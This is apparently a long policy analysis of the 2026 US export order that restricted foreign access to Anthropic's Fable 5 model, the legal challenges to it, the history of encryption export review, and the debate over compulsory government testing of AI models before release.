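A published evaluation would settle this. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75* mentions reports that, a few days after the president signed Executive Order 14409, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. If the reports are right, the instruction either did not last or did not cover foreign models, because CAISI published its work on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July.

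Kessler also explained why no other department had reviewed the order. When a company applies for an export licence, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review the application. He said an is-informed letter does not need their approval because it imposes a licence requirement instead of deciding an application.

That is a reasonable way to handle the usual letter, which stops one shipment to one suspicious customer, but it is less suitable for an order that removes a product from the world market. The four House members also argued that the law behind the June letter requires public notice and consultation between departments before Commerce treats something as an emerging technology. Kessler's explanation does not address that point. The formal process also left out the NSA, which Executive Order 14409 had just put in charge of judging models' cyber capability. By the end of June,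 according to Capacity, the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to clear Fable 5, so other departments did take part in deciding whether to lift the controls.

In *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, Swift (2026) reports that Kessler described the restrictions as a step toward objective standards for the whole government. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, doubted that the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in Executive Order 14409.

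### The legal claim

The order depends on four propositions:

1. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
2. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.
3. An AI model is itself an item that the EAR cover.
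4. A developer that lets a foreigner use the model over a network has released it to that person, and this counts as an export.

Lutnick cited a power in ECRA and a provision of the EAR. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the ECRA power before. The EAR provision is older, but it concerns particular countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, describes as odd Lutnick's use of the provision to restrict every foreigner. It adds that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave the concern a factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

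The government could defend the worldwide scope as a guard against false identities, but that argument supports stricter identity checks at least as well as a ban on foreigners. Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries, and a Chinese intelligence officer could try to get around the block by opening an account in Canada under a false name. The same officer could also pose as an American, whom an export control does not cover.

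#### What the controlled item is

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be controlling. The weights fit export law best, since they are a file containing the technology. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein notes that these employees might include some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick did not exempt them until two weeks after the order, and then only for Mythos 5.

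Another candidate is the model's output, since working attack code might count as technology under the EAR. Controlling outputs would avoid the question of whether access to a model is a release, because the user plainly receives the output. The Harvard essay argues against this reading because Lutnick's letter named the models but no specific outputs. It also questions whether BIS can treat outputs the model has not yet generated as already released.

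That leaves use of the running model, which is what the order restricted in practice. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign use would have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous outputs. The legal question would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

The AI Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights was still law in June, although both Lawfare and the Harvard blog treated the rule as already rescinded. Enforcing the entry would not have helped the department much, because it did not cover access over a network.

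#### Whether access is an export

The Harvard essay's main argument is that it would be "a considerable stretch" to treat someone's use of Fable 5 as a "release" of the model. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely potential access to technology is not one, because it reveals nothing. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code.

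The government's best reply is that a rival could distil the model from its answers. The essay responds by comparing those answers to object code, the translated version of a programmer's source code that a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the EAR leave object code out of the deemed-export rule. The essay argues that if that possibility doesn't make object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answers one. This helps a foreign user in California more than one in Toronto, because the exclusion is part of the rule on releases inside the United States.

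BIS's past advice on remote use also weakens the department's case. According to Mayer Brown, companies across the industry relied on BIS's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. BIS can change how it reads its rules, but companies had no warning that it had.

Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. The Senate has not passed the bill. If enacted, it would strengthen a future order like the one of 12 June, but the department would still have to show that the model is subject to the EAR.

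The Harvard essay also suggests that Fable 5 might have been exempt from control under the exclusion for published software, because so many people had access to it. This argument looks weak, because the exclusion requires that people be free to pass the item on, and Anthropic let the public use the model without giving anyone a copy.

Sanctions law does not offer an easier route either. The Treasury already uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the Act bars controls on "informational materials", which could include a model's answers.

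A court might still have upheld at least part of the order. The department had a good case for restricting foreigners' access to the weights, and a plausible one for restricting outputs that amount to attack tools. Its case was weakest for restricting ordinary work, which is what the great majority of the people affected were using the model for.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, so the court challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that the complaint relies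 on Legion's contractual right to use the model. Legion argues that the government exceeded its powers under ECRA and the emergency-powers statute, and that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials.

The department withdrew the controls a week later, and no ruling has been reported since. The government can now argue that the case is moot, since the court has no order left to vacate. Legion could reply that Lutnick claimed the right to revise the requirement when circumstances change. American courts sometimes hear a case after the defendant has stopped the disputed conduct, if the defendant could easily start again. Unless this court does, the next developer to receive such a letter will have no precedent on the same legal questions.

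### What the November rule settles

The chip rule of November 2026 restricts remote access without declaring that access is an export. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement attaches to the hardware and also applies if a data centre starts renting Chinese companies more computing power than permitted after its chips have arrived. BIS can therefore say that it is regulating where chips go and what people use them for, as it has long done.

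The argument is harder to make about data centres that had their chips and Chinese customers before the rule. They must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are contestable.

The rule does not cover models, so it does not settle whether a foreigner who uses one over a network receives an export. Its reasoning is hard to apply to models, because Anthropic's customers receive no hardware whose use BIS could restrict. The rule also removed the entry for model weights, which left nothing on the control list that describes a large closed model. To control another model quickly, BIS would again have to rely on general powers like those Lutnick cited in June.

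The rule's procedure is very different from that of the June letter. The rule has a numerical limit that a data centre operator can calculate, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that officials outside Commerce, at the Treasury and the National Security Council, directed and wrote it. The government can evidently regulate remote access by a published rule when what it controls is easy to count. A comparable rule for models would need a published capability threshold.

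### A limit without a letter

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would at first go only to selected partners. The company had shown the government what the model could do, and the administration had asked it to limit the release. Fortune (2026) described the partners as approved by the US government. OpenAI wrote that their participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean only that it sent a list. It called the limited release a short-term step toward broader availability within weeks, and said that such reviews were not sustainable.

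Because there was no order, no text shows which description of the arrangement is right, and nobody had anything to challenge. Legion could sue over Lutnick's first letter because it cited its legal authority and the press had a copy within days. A customer waiting for GPT-5.6 could hardly sue over a request that OpenAI had accepted.

The request also went further than export law can. Export controls apply to foreigners, and Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. The limit on GPT-5.6 applied directly to Americans who were not among the partners.

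One person familiar with the June order described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". An administration official said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration first. GPT-5.6 may have been an early example. This disrupted customers much less than what happened to Fable 5, because no one's work depended on GPT-5.6 yet.

### Whether a binding test would have prevented the shutdown

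The government tested Fable 5's safeguards before the public release, knew the launch date and, by Anthropic's account, raised no objection. A law requiring access before release would have given officials little that they did not already have.

A few days after the order, Tech Policy Press pointed out that CAISI was already evaluating models, but that no published standard specified which findings would lead to which restrictions. A favourable test result therefore did not protect Anthropic, nor would an unfavourable one have given officials clear power to stop the launch.

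If such a rule had existed and BIS had cleared Fable 5 on 8 June, Amazon's report would still have arrived on 11 June. No sensible government would promise to ignore new evidence, so officials would have had to decide whether to reopen the case. Under a standard that allowed no bypass of the safeguards at all, Fable 5 and every other model on the market would have failed. Under a standard that ruled out only bypasses that gave users a dangerous ability they could not get elsewhere, officials could have given the same tasks to a few older models. If Anthropic's results are right, that comparison would have shown within days that there was no reason to withdraw the model.

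More testing before the launch would probably not have found the technique that came to light two days after the release, since thousands of hours of attempts had already missed it. A popular model has far more users than testers, and some users will find things the testers missed. The procedure for dealing with such discoveries therefore matters as much as the test. A licence could give the developer a fixed time to repair a minor bypass while the model stays available, and require immediate suspension for a serious one.

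Anthropic has begun to draft a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious a bypass is. It would score each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. These criteria are sensible, but CAISI would be a better owner of the scale because the companies would be writing the standard for judging their own products.

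A binding process would have helped the government too. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to repair a dangerous flaw, officials needed a way to compel a repair. The tool they had was a restriction on foreigners, but an American criminal could have used the same bypass. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Under such a process, officials could have ordered the company to fix the filters for all users by a deadline.

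None of this would have resolved the earlier dispute over the South Korean company, because no test of Mythos could settle who should have it. The approved list of 26 June addressed that question directly, and the government could have agreed such a list with Anthropic before the launch. If the dispute was the real reason for the order, as the Washington Post's sources suggest, even a perfect test of Fable 5 might not have kept it online.

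## Encryption: the earlier case of government review before export

American officials have reviewed encryption software before export for decades. This software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. US intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so the government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading. It gave up most of that effort around 2000 but kept a 30-day review of technical details for a short list of products. Supporters of testing AI models can cite that review, though opponents can respond that the broader control failed.

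### Encryption as a munition

After the Second World War, nearly all the customers for encryption were governments and armies, and US law classed it as a munition, along with guns and fighter aircraft. An exporter needed a separate State Department licence for each sale, naming the product and the customer. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, describe how these controls became harder to justify in the 1970s, when IBM and university researchers developed powerful encryption methods for civilian use. The NSA hoped that an academic committee would recommend legal limits on publishing such research, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for an opinion.

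Export control worked better for the government, and it affected Americans too. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to maintain two versions of each product, so its American customers often got the weaker encryption.

Licensing also gave officials detailed information about what encryption products could do, because any company that wanted to export one had to apply. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study for Congress, identified gathering this information as one of the two main purposes of the export controls, along with delaying the spread of strong encryption.

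### Forty bits

Officials used key length to separate civilian encryption from military encryption. An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible one, and a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on quick export approval for products that used two of RSA's methods with keys of up to 40 bits.

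A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. According to Diffie and Landau, a personal computer of 1992 could find the right one in about a month. The government's own standard for unclassified data used 56-bit keys, which would have taken 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as long to search, or about 5,500 years on the same computer.

The compromise suited neither companies nor the NSA. A month of secrecy was too short to protect a company's product plans. Even weak encryption would have hampered the NSA if enough people used it, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select or discard each message.

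The State Department checked these products with a simple test before export. It sent the maker some data and a random key, and the maker encrypted the data with its product and returned the result. If the result matched the known answer, the product moved to the Commerce Department's more lenient list. The test confirmed that the product contained the approved method but could not rule out a stronger one, so the State Department also required that users and other programs be unable to alter the encryption. It set out these conditions in a newsletter instead of the Federal Register, so it could change them without public comment.

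Key length was easy to check, like the performance figure that BIS now uses for chips. But it did not separate military products from civilian ones, because encryption strong enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer is also strong enough to protect a top-secret message.

The government also could not easily control software that people copied freely. Philip Zimmermann's email program PGP used keys far longer than the rules allowed, and a federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before dropping the case. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read, and the government did not challenge it.

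### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed to let people have strong encryption if the government could get the key. The NSA had developed a chip for telephones, called Clipper, with 80-bit keys. Each chip had a unique key of its own, which the government would split into two parts and store with two separate agencies. The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) sets out how investigators would listen to a suspect's call:

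1. They get a court order and record the encrypted call.
2. They use a key common to the whole family of chips to read the serial number of the suspect's chip.
3. They take the serial number and the court order to the two agencies, which hand over their parts of that chip's key.
4. They combine the parts, recover the key for that call and decrypt it.

Manufacturers could choose whether to use the chip. Its encryption method was classified, but the White House offered to let outside experts study the details and publish their findings. A similar panel of outside experts could check the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409.

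The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, objected at once that the administration had chosen a solution before holding an inquiry, and that other developers might have more secure designs than the NSA's (EFF 1993).

The administration used export rules to make the Clipper chip attractive. In its *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994), the White House promised that companies could export Clipper products to most countries, while the most sophisticated encryption of other kinds would stay restricted. It named NIST and a Treasury unit as the holders of the keys. Using Clipper was voluntary, but a company that refused had a harder time selling strong encryption abroad. AI developers face a similar choice when the government invites them to a voluntary test.

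Few customers bought Clipper products. A foreign company had an obvious reason to avoid a telephone whose keys two American agencies held.

### The move to the Commerce Department

In 1996 a National Research Council committee recommended letting companies easily export products with 56-bit keys and raising that limit as technology improved. According to Tech Monitor, the committee warned that strict controls would lead foreign competitors to meet demand American companies could not. The committee also opposed immediate, aggressive promotion of schemes like Clipper.

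In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, whose normal rules were much more favourable to exporters. The State Department had no deadline for deciding on a munitions licence, while the Commerce Department had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president. Commerce also normally had to consider whether foreigners could buy an equivalent product elsewhere. But the officials who had handled encryption moved with it, and the new rules denied encryption software the exceptions that covered other software when it was already public or available from foreign sources.

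### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence for the program, a plain-English version of it, and his academic paper about it, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper. He sued in February 1995. A federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. In 1997 she ruled the same way on the Commerce Department's new rules.

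The government appealed. It argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can directly control a computer, and the NSA wanted encryption software controlled "solely on the basis of what it does". Two of the three appeal judges disagreed. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) compares cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations, and concludes that code does not lose its protection because it also does something. The majority then found these faults in the licensing system:

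- Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, which hardly limited their discretion.
- They had 90 days to decide, but the limit disappeared if they referred the application to the president.
- An applicant whom they refused could not go to court.

The majority called its ruling narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code, the translated version that a computer runs. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought that most people who export encryption code want to use it rather than discuss it. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules as they applied to him, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

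This opinion is no longer law. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it on 30 September 1999, when it voted to rehear the case before a larger panel (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the government changed its rules first, and the court sent the case back to Patel in April 2000.

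Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but Patel ruled in 2003 that he lacked standing to sue because he faced no concrete threat. By then a government lawyer had promised in court not to enforce several parts of the rules. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) notes that Patel did not decide whether the rules were constitutional. Her 1997 ruling remains well known, but other judges do not have to follow it, and the government has since replaced the rules it concerned.

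Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him in 1997 that export controls covered four of his five programs. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but might need a licence to export an electronic version. A trial judge held that source code was too functional for the First Amendment to protect it.

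In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that source code is protected speech. But it added that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the regulation would reduce it. The court sent the case back for reconsideration under the amended rules without deciding whether licensing was lawful.

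*Junger* is therefore good authority that source code is speech, but neither case left in place an appeals court ruling that export licensing of code is unconstitutional. Whether either case helps an AI developer depends on how closely a model resembles source code.

### What the government still reviews

The Commerce Department's new rules of 14 January 2000 greatly relaxed the controls, and the industry considered this a victory. BIS relaxed the controls further in the Federal Register's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010), which let companies classify most of their encryption products themselves and kept the 30-day review for only a few categories.

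The current text is section 740.17 of the EAR, which BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* reproduces. It creates a licence exception, which lets companies export without individual licences if they follow these procedures:

| Product | What the maker files | When it can export |
|---|---|---|
| Most ordinary products, including most mass-market software | Its own classification, in a yearly report | At once |
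| Encryption chips and code libraries, non-standard encryption, some forensic and network-analysis tools | A classification request | At once to a list of friendly countries, elsewhere after 30 days |
| Large network equipment, unpublished source code, products customized for governments, quantum cryptography, tools for breaking into networks | A classification request, then sales reports twice a year | Mostly the same, but many foreign government customers need a licence |

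The exception does not cover countries under the strictest US embargoes. Exporters of some products in the middle row also have to report their sales.

Published source code is largely exempt from the procedure because section 742.15(b) of the EAR puts it outside the regulations. Since 2021, only authors who publish non-standard encryption have had to notify officials by email. Bernstein could probably post Snuffle today after sending at most one email. A company that sells source code without publishing it must still file a classification request.

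The regulation does not name the NSA, but it directs every request and report to an "Encryption Request Coordinator" at Fort Meade, Maryland, the agency's headquarters. An August 2026 copy of BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 742* still gives that destination for companies' yearly reports.

### One product through the review

Suppose an American company makes a device that encrypts the traffic between a firm's offices. It uses 256-bit keys and handles 1,000 megabits per second. The company wants to sell it in Germany, which is on the list of friendly countries, and in Brazil, which is not.

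1. The company compares the device with the regulation. Equipment of this kind counts as network infrastructure if its keys are longer than 80 bits and it encrypts at least 250 megabits per second, so the company cannot simply classify the device itself.
2. On 1 March it files a classification request online, with answers to a technical questionnaire. Officials at BIS and Fort Meade review it.
3. From that day the company can sell the device in Germany, even to the German government.
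4. If officials ask for more information, the company has 14 days to reply and can request up to 14 more. BIS can also put the request on hold, which stops the 30-day clock.
5. If BIS has raised no objection by 31 March, the company can sell to private firms in Brazil. A ten-day hold would move that date to 10 April. A sale to the Brazilian army would still need a licence.
6. By 1 August the company reports its sales for the first half of the year.

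The company can export if BIS does not answer within 30 days. But BIS can put a request on hold for any reason it considers necessary for an accurate classification, so the wait can be much longer.

The company needs a new review if it changes the encryption method or raises the device's speed enough to affect its eligibility, but not for ordinary software updates. If it only lengthens the keys, it sends a notice before exporting the new version. In 1992 a longer key could have disqualified the device from quick approval.

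### The same steps for an AI model

| | Encryption product | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What the government receives | Answers to a technical questionnaire | Access to the running model or its weights, preferably without safeguards |
| What officials examine | The encryption method, key length and speed | How often the model completes dangerous tasks |
| Who knows the answer beforehand | The maker | Often nobody |
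| Time allowed | 30 days, plus any holds | Up to 30 days under Executive Order 14409, if the developer agrees |
| How long the finding holds | Until the maker changes the encryption | Until someone adds better tools or trains the model further |

The maker of an encryption device gives up much less than an AI developer that hands over its model's weights. The device maker's questionnaire answers may contain trade secrets, but stealing them would not give a thief a working product, whereas copying a model's weights would. An AI developer that objects to handing over weights is therefore objecting to something that section 740.17 does not require of encryption companies.

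More importantly, officials reviewing an encryption device check a description of it, because an engineer chose its key length and can look it up. With a new model, they have to run experiments to discover what it can do. The encryption rule's 30 days are enough to read a form and ask a few questions, but the same period has to cover all of a model's testing, including any repeat runs.

One category in the encryption rule does come close to describing the ability officials feared in Fable 5. It covers tools "capable of attacking, denying, disrupting or otherwise impairing" computer networks, without specifying a test score. This works because someone who builds such a tool knows what it is for, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model may find out only afterwards that it can do the same. The category also applies only to products that contain encryption, so it would be a poor basis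 for controlling models. But BIS attached a useful condition to it, which is that a company cannot rely on the licence exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

An encryption product that never changes becomes easier to break as computers get faster, so the NSA has less reason each year to worry about an old approval. But an old approval of an AI model becomes more worrying over time, because users can give the model better tools.

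### How far the precedent reaches

The surviving encryption review shows that the United States will accept a compulsory technical examination before export when few products need it, the deadline is short, and exporters may proceed if the government does not respond. It is a precedent for assessing products in advance, because the government learns about them before most of the world can buy them. A similar review of AI models would cover only those that go beyond what is freely available. Their developers could serve customers in allied countries as soon as they filed, and those elsewhere after 30 days unless officials objected.

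Approval by default is less risky for encryption than for AI models, though. If the NSA overlooks something in a questionnaire, it may lose access to some foreign messages. If testers run out of time on an open-weight model that can attack networks, the developer can publish it, and the release can't be undone. A law on models might therefore need to let officials extend the deadline when a test produces an alarming result, but developers would fear that officials would use any result to justify an extension.

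The broader control on encryption gives opponents of testing their best evidence. Munitions law barred exports whether or not the ban would keep the product from the buyer. That did less damage when American companies faced little competition. By the 1990s the computer industries of Europe and Asia were growing fast, and an American company could lose a sale because of the ban while the customer bought encryption elsewhere. The government relaxed the control in 2000 partly because of this competition, but also because online commerce needed strong encryption and the government faced a rehearing in a case it had lost in every court so far.

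Open AI models are close to the best closed ones but still trail them by some months. Export controls can still delay access to some abilities by that long, which they could not do for encryption that anyone could copy out of a book. If open models catch up, a licence requirement for American models will have the same weakness as the old limits on key length.

In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th and the 21st Centuries*, Diffie and Landau (2007) wanted officials in all areas of export control to check more often whether foreigners could get the same thing elsewhere, give exporters timely answers, and periodically review whether the controls worked. They also wanted exporters to be able to appeal more decisions to the federal courts. The June 2026 order to Anthropic, which had no end date, fell well short of these proposals.

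## The reasons for resisting government access, and the replies

By late 2026 few people with influence over American AI policy wanted to end government testing altogether. The White House had its own voluntary scheme, and OpenAI and Anthropic had been giving federal testers access to their models since 2024. The disagreement was over whether testing should be compulsory, whether its rules should be public, and what officials could do with a bad result.

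### Where the parties stood

The White House preferred agreements to laws. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised this approach when the administration announced its September accord with six companies. Earlier that month, Trump had dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and claimed that the industry already had enough regulation, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Even so, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers in October to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

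David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told CBS News that making AI safe is the developers' job. He said companies that cannot do it should step aside for others that can.

OpenAI accepted the administration's limits on GPT-5.6 in June but said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis company RANE. But it supports national rules and has asked policymakers to give the Commerce Department's testing centre more money. These positions are consistent, because a company can want a rule it can read in advance and still dislike a request that arrives just before a launch. Anthropic goes further and wants a statute that would let the government block unsafe releases through a judge.

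The civil-liberties groups mostly object to secrecy. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation lead the coalition of more than 25 organizations that wants the White House to publish its testing framework, as Stan reports. Open-weight developers have had less say, because the White House left most of them out when it previewed the framework.

Voters seem less worried about delay than the White House is. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development.

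### Delay and the lead over China

Sacks makes this argument most often. In June he warned that the United States could lose the AI race to China if it created "an FDA for AI", referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which has to approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it. He put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

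Sacks is right about an agency as slow as the FDA, which aims to finish a standard drug review in about ten months. A review that long would use up the whole lead he describes. A 30-day test would use up much less of it, and Sacks welcomed that limit in Executive Order 14409.

Even if testing held up every release by a full month, the delays would not add up, because a developer can train its next model while officials test the current one. If a developer finished a new model every four months, customers would get each one, including the tenth, a month late. Testing would slow progress more if the developer needed revenue or user feedback from one model to build the next. Sacks also told CBS News that China would "race ahead" if America paused all development. That is probably true, but a test before release does not stop anyone from training.

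A short lead also makes export controls less useful. Open models trail the best closed ones by an estimated four to seven months, and a 30-day test takes up between a seventh and a quarter of that time. If officials then refuse a licence, they can keep the ability from most foreigners for perhaps another few months, which is worthwhile if software makers use the time to fix their products. Once an open model catches up, the refusal only costs the American company its foreign sales. So any refusal should lapse, or at least come up for review, when a comparable model is free to download.

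The size of the lead depends on the task. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that Kimi K3 beat the best American models at some work, such as building the visible part of websites. Its developer admitted that it trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and Kimi K3 was well behind on the institutes' hacking tests. A government that controls hacking ability should look at the gap in hacking, which may be wider or narrower than the gap that worries Sacks.

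Nobody has measured how a month's delay affects a developer's competitive position. Based on the available evidence, delay is a strong argument against long reviews but a weak one against a short review that runs alongside the developer's own tests.

### From a voluntary test to a licence

Sacks expects government review to lead to censorship. On a podcast in November, days after Democrats won control of Congress, he predicted that every frontier model would need approval from a federal AI department, which would withhold it until the developer satisfied its concerns. He expected those concerns to include "disinformation and misinformation", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan account that quotes him at length.

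Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, campaigned for such an agency, with the power to inspect laboratories, block releases and order a shutdown. The events of June 2026 also give the worry some support. Trump signed an order disclaiming any compulsory licence. Ten days later Anthropic needed a licence, and two weeks after that OpenAI limited a release at the administration's request.

But the Commerce Department imposed Anthropic's licence requirement under export law, not as the result of a test, and could have done so even if no official had ever examined a model. Keeping tests voluntary also wouldn't stop Congress from creating other powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the homeland security secretary order AI products throttled, suspended or shut down.

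A voluntary scheme may give developers less protection than a compulsory one, because a statute that requires a test can also limit it. Congress could list the abilities that officials may examine, set a deadline and let companies go to court. Gottheimer's bill already has such a list, and nothing on it would give an official grounds to object to a model's politics. A later Congress could add to the list, but government review does not always expand; the encryption review became much narrower after 2000.

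Until January 2029, a bill creating Sacks's department would need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses, while another export order would need only a letter from the commerce secretary. For now, developers who fear a licensing system have more reason to worry about the government's existing discretion over exports than about a testing law.

### Publishing a model as speech

American courts are most suspicious of a restriction on speech when it applies before publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed that printing them would harm national security. If a model's weights are speech, courts would be similarly suspicious of a rule against publishing them without official approval. Daniel Bernstein won a case about his encryption program on similar reasoning,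 though the appeals court withdrew its opinion. Extending the argument to models would help open-weight developers most, and civil-liberties lawyers have the most experience making it.

This argument fits weights less well than source code. Programmers write source code partly to explain their methods to one another, but nobody writes a model's weights, and a person who reads through them learns almost nothing. Still, researchers study published weights with software, and a laboratory may publish them as a contribution to science. A court could reasonably rule either way.

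The design of the law might matter more than that question. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court accepted that a state may review films before release if the censor decides quickly, goes to court to uphold a ban and carries the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft bill, under which the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge, comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. The June letter did not, because it had no end date and Anthropic got no hearing. Warner's bill would delay publication without requiring anyone's approval. Requiring developers to hand over a copy on the day of release would hardly restrain publication, but it would also come too late to prevent anything.

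A severe enough danger can persuade a judge to stop publication. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on hydrogen bomb design. The government dropped the case a few months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere. By analogy, the government would have its best chance of defending a restraint on open weights when a model can do extreme harm and has no published equivalent, which is also when a control would do the most good.

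The First Amendment argument is much weaker for closed models, because a company that sells access over a network is not trying to publish the weights. The law remains unsettled, so a cautious legislator would write a narrow rule with quick access to a court, but the First Amendment is a much weaker reason to have no test at all.

### Weights and trade secrets in government hands

A developer that hands over its weights has to trust the government's security as well as its own. The NSA's record gives some reason for concern. In 2016 and 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools obtained from the agency, and attackers used one of them in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals. Attackers could do comparable damage with a stolen model, and its developer would lose an asset that was very expensive to build.

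The usual reply is that the weights may not be safe where they are. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing them from American companies, which would give it more access to some models than the US government has. If this is happening, it also weakens export controls generally, because a licence requirement does not affect a government that already has the weights.

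A second copy of a model increases the risk of theft even when the developer's security is poor, but the increase is proportionally smaller. Suppose that thieves have a 10% chance of stealing a model from its developer in a given year and a 1% chance of stealing the government's copy. If the two risks are independent, the government's copy raises the total risk from 10% to 10.9%. If the developer cuts its own risk to 1%, the government's copy raises the total from 1% to almost 2%. The objection to giving the government a copy is therefore stronger when the developer's own security is better.

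Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, but a developer may also worry about what the government will do with the secrets it keeps. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as part of its work. If its testers see a model find an unknown flaw in a popular program, they may prefer to exploit the flaw rather than tell the program's maker.

None of this is an argument against testing a model in a sealed installation on the developer's premises, though that would mean more work and suspicion on both sides.

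### Too few testers and too little money

The people who raise this objection mostly want more testing. The Commerce Department's centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill from Jay Obernolte would give the centre a basis in law and $20 million a year, though he believes it will eventually need closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, agreed at a hearing in July that the centre could use more resources. He said skilled testers can easily earn more in the private sector.

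If each tester costs an assumed $400,000 a year in salary and overheads, $10 million pays for 25 of them and leaves nothing for computers. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports a smaller difference, with Britain having almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Transformer also points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on their June models list several weaknesses found by the British testers and none found by the Americans.

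Transformer describes the American testers' technical talent as among the strongest in Washington, and they helped to assess Kimi K3 within a week. Other officials, however, can disregard their findings. Transformer reports that the centre apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the June shutdown, but that its findings had little influence on the decision.

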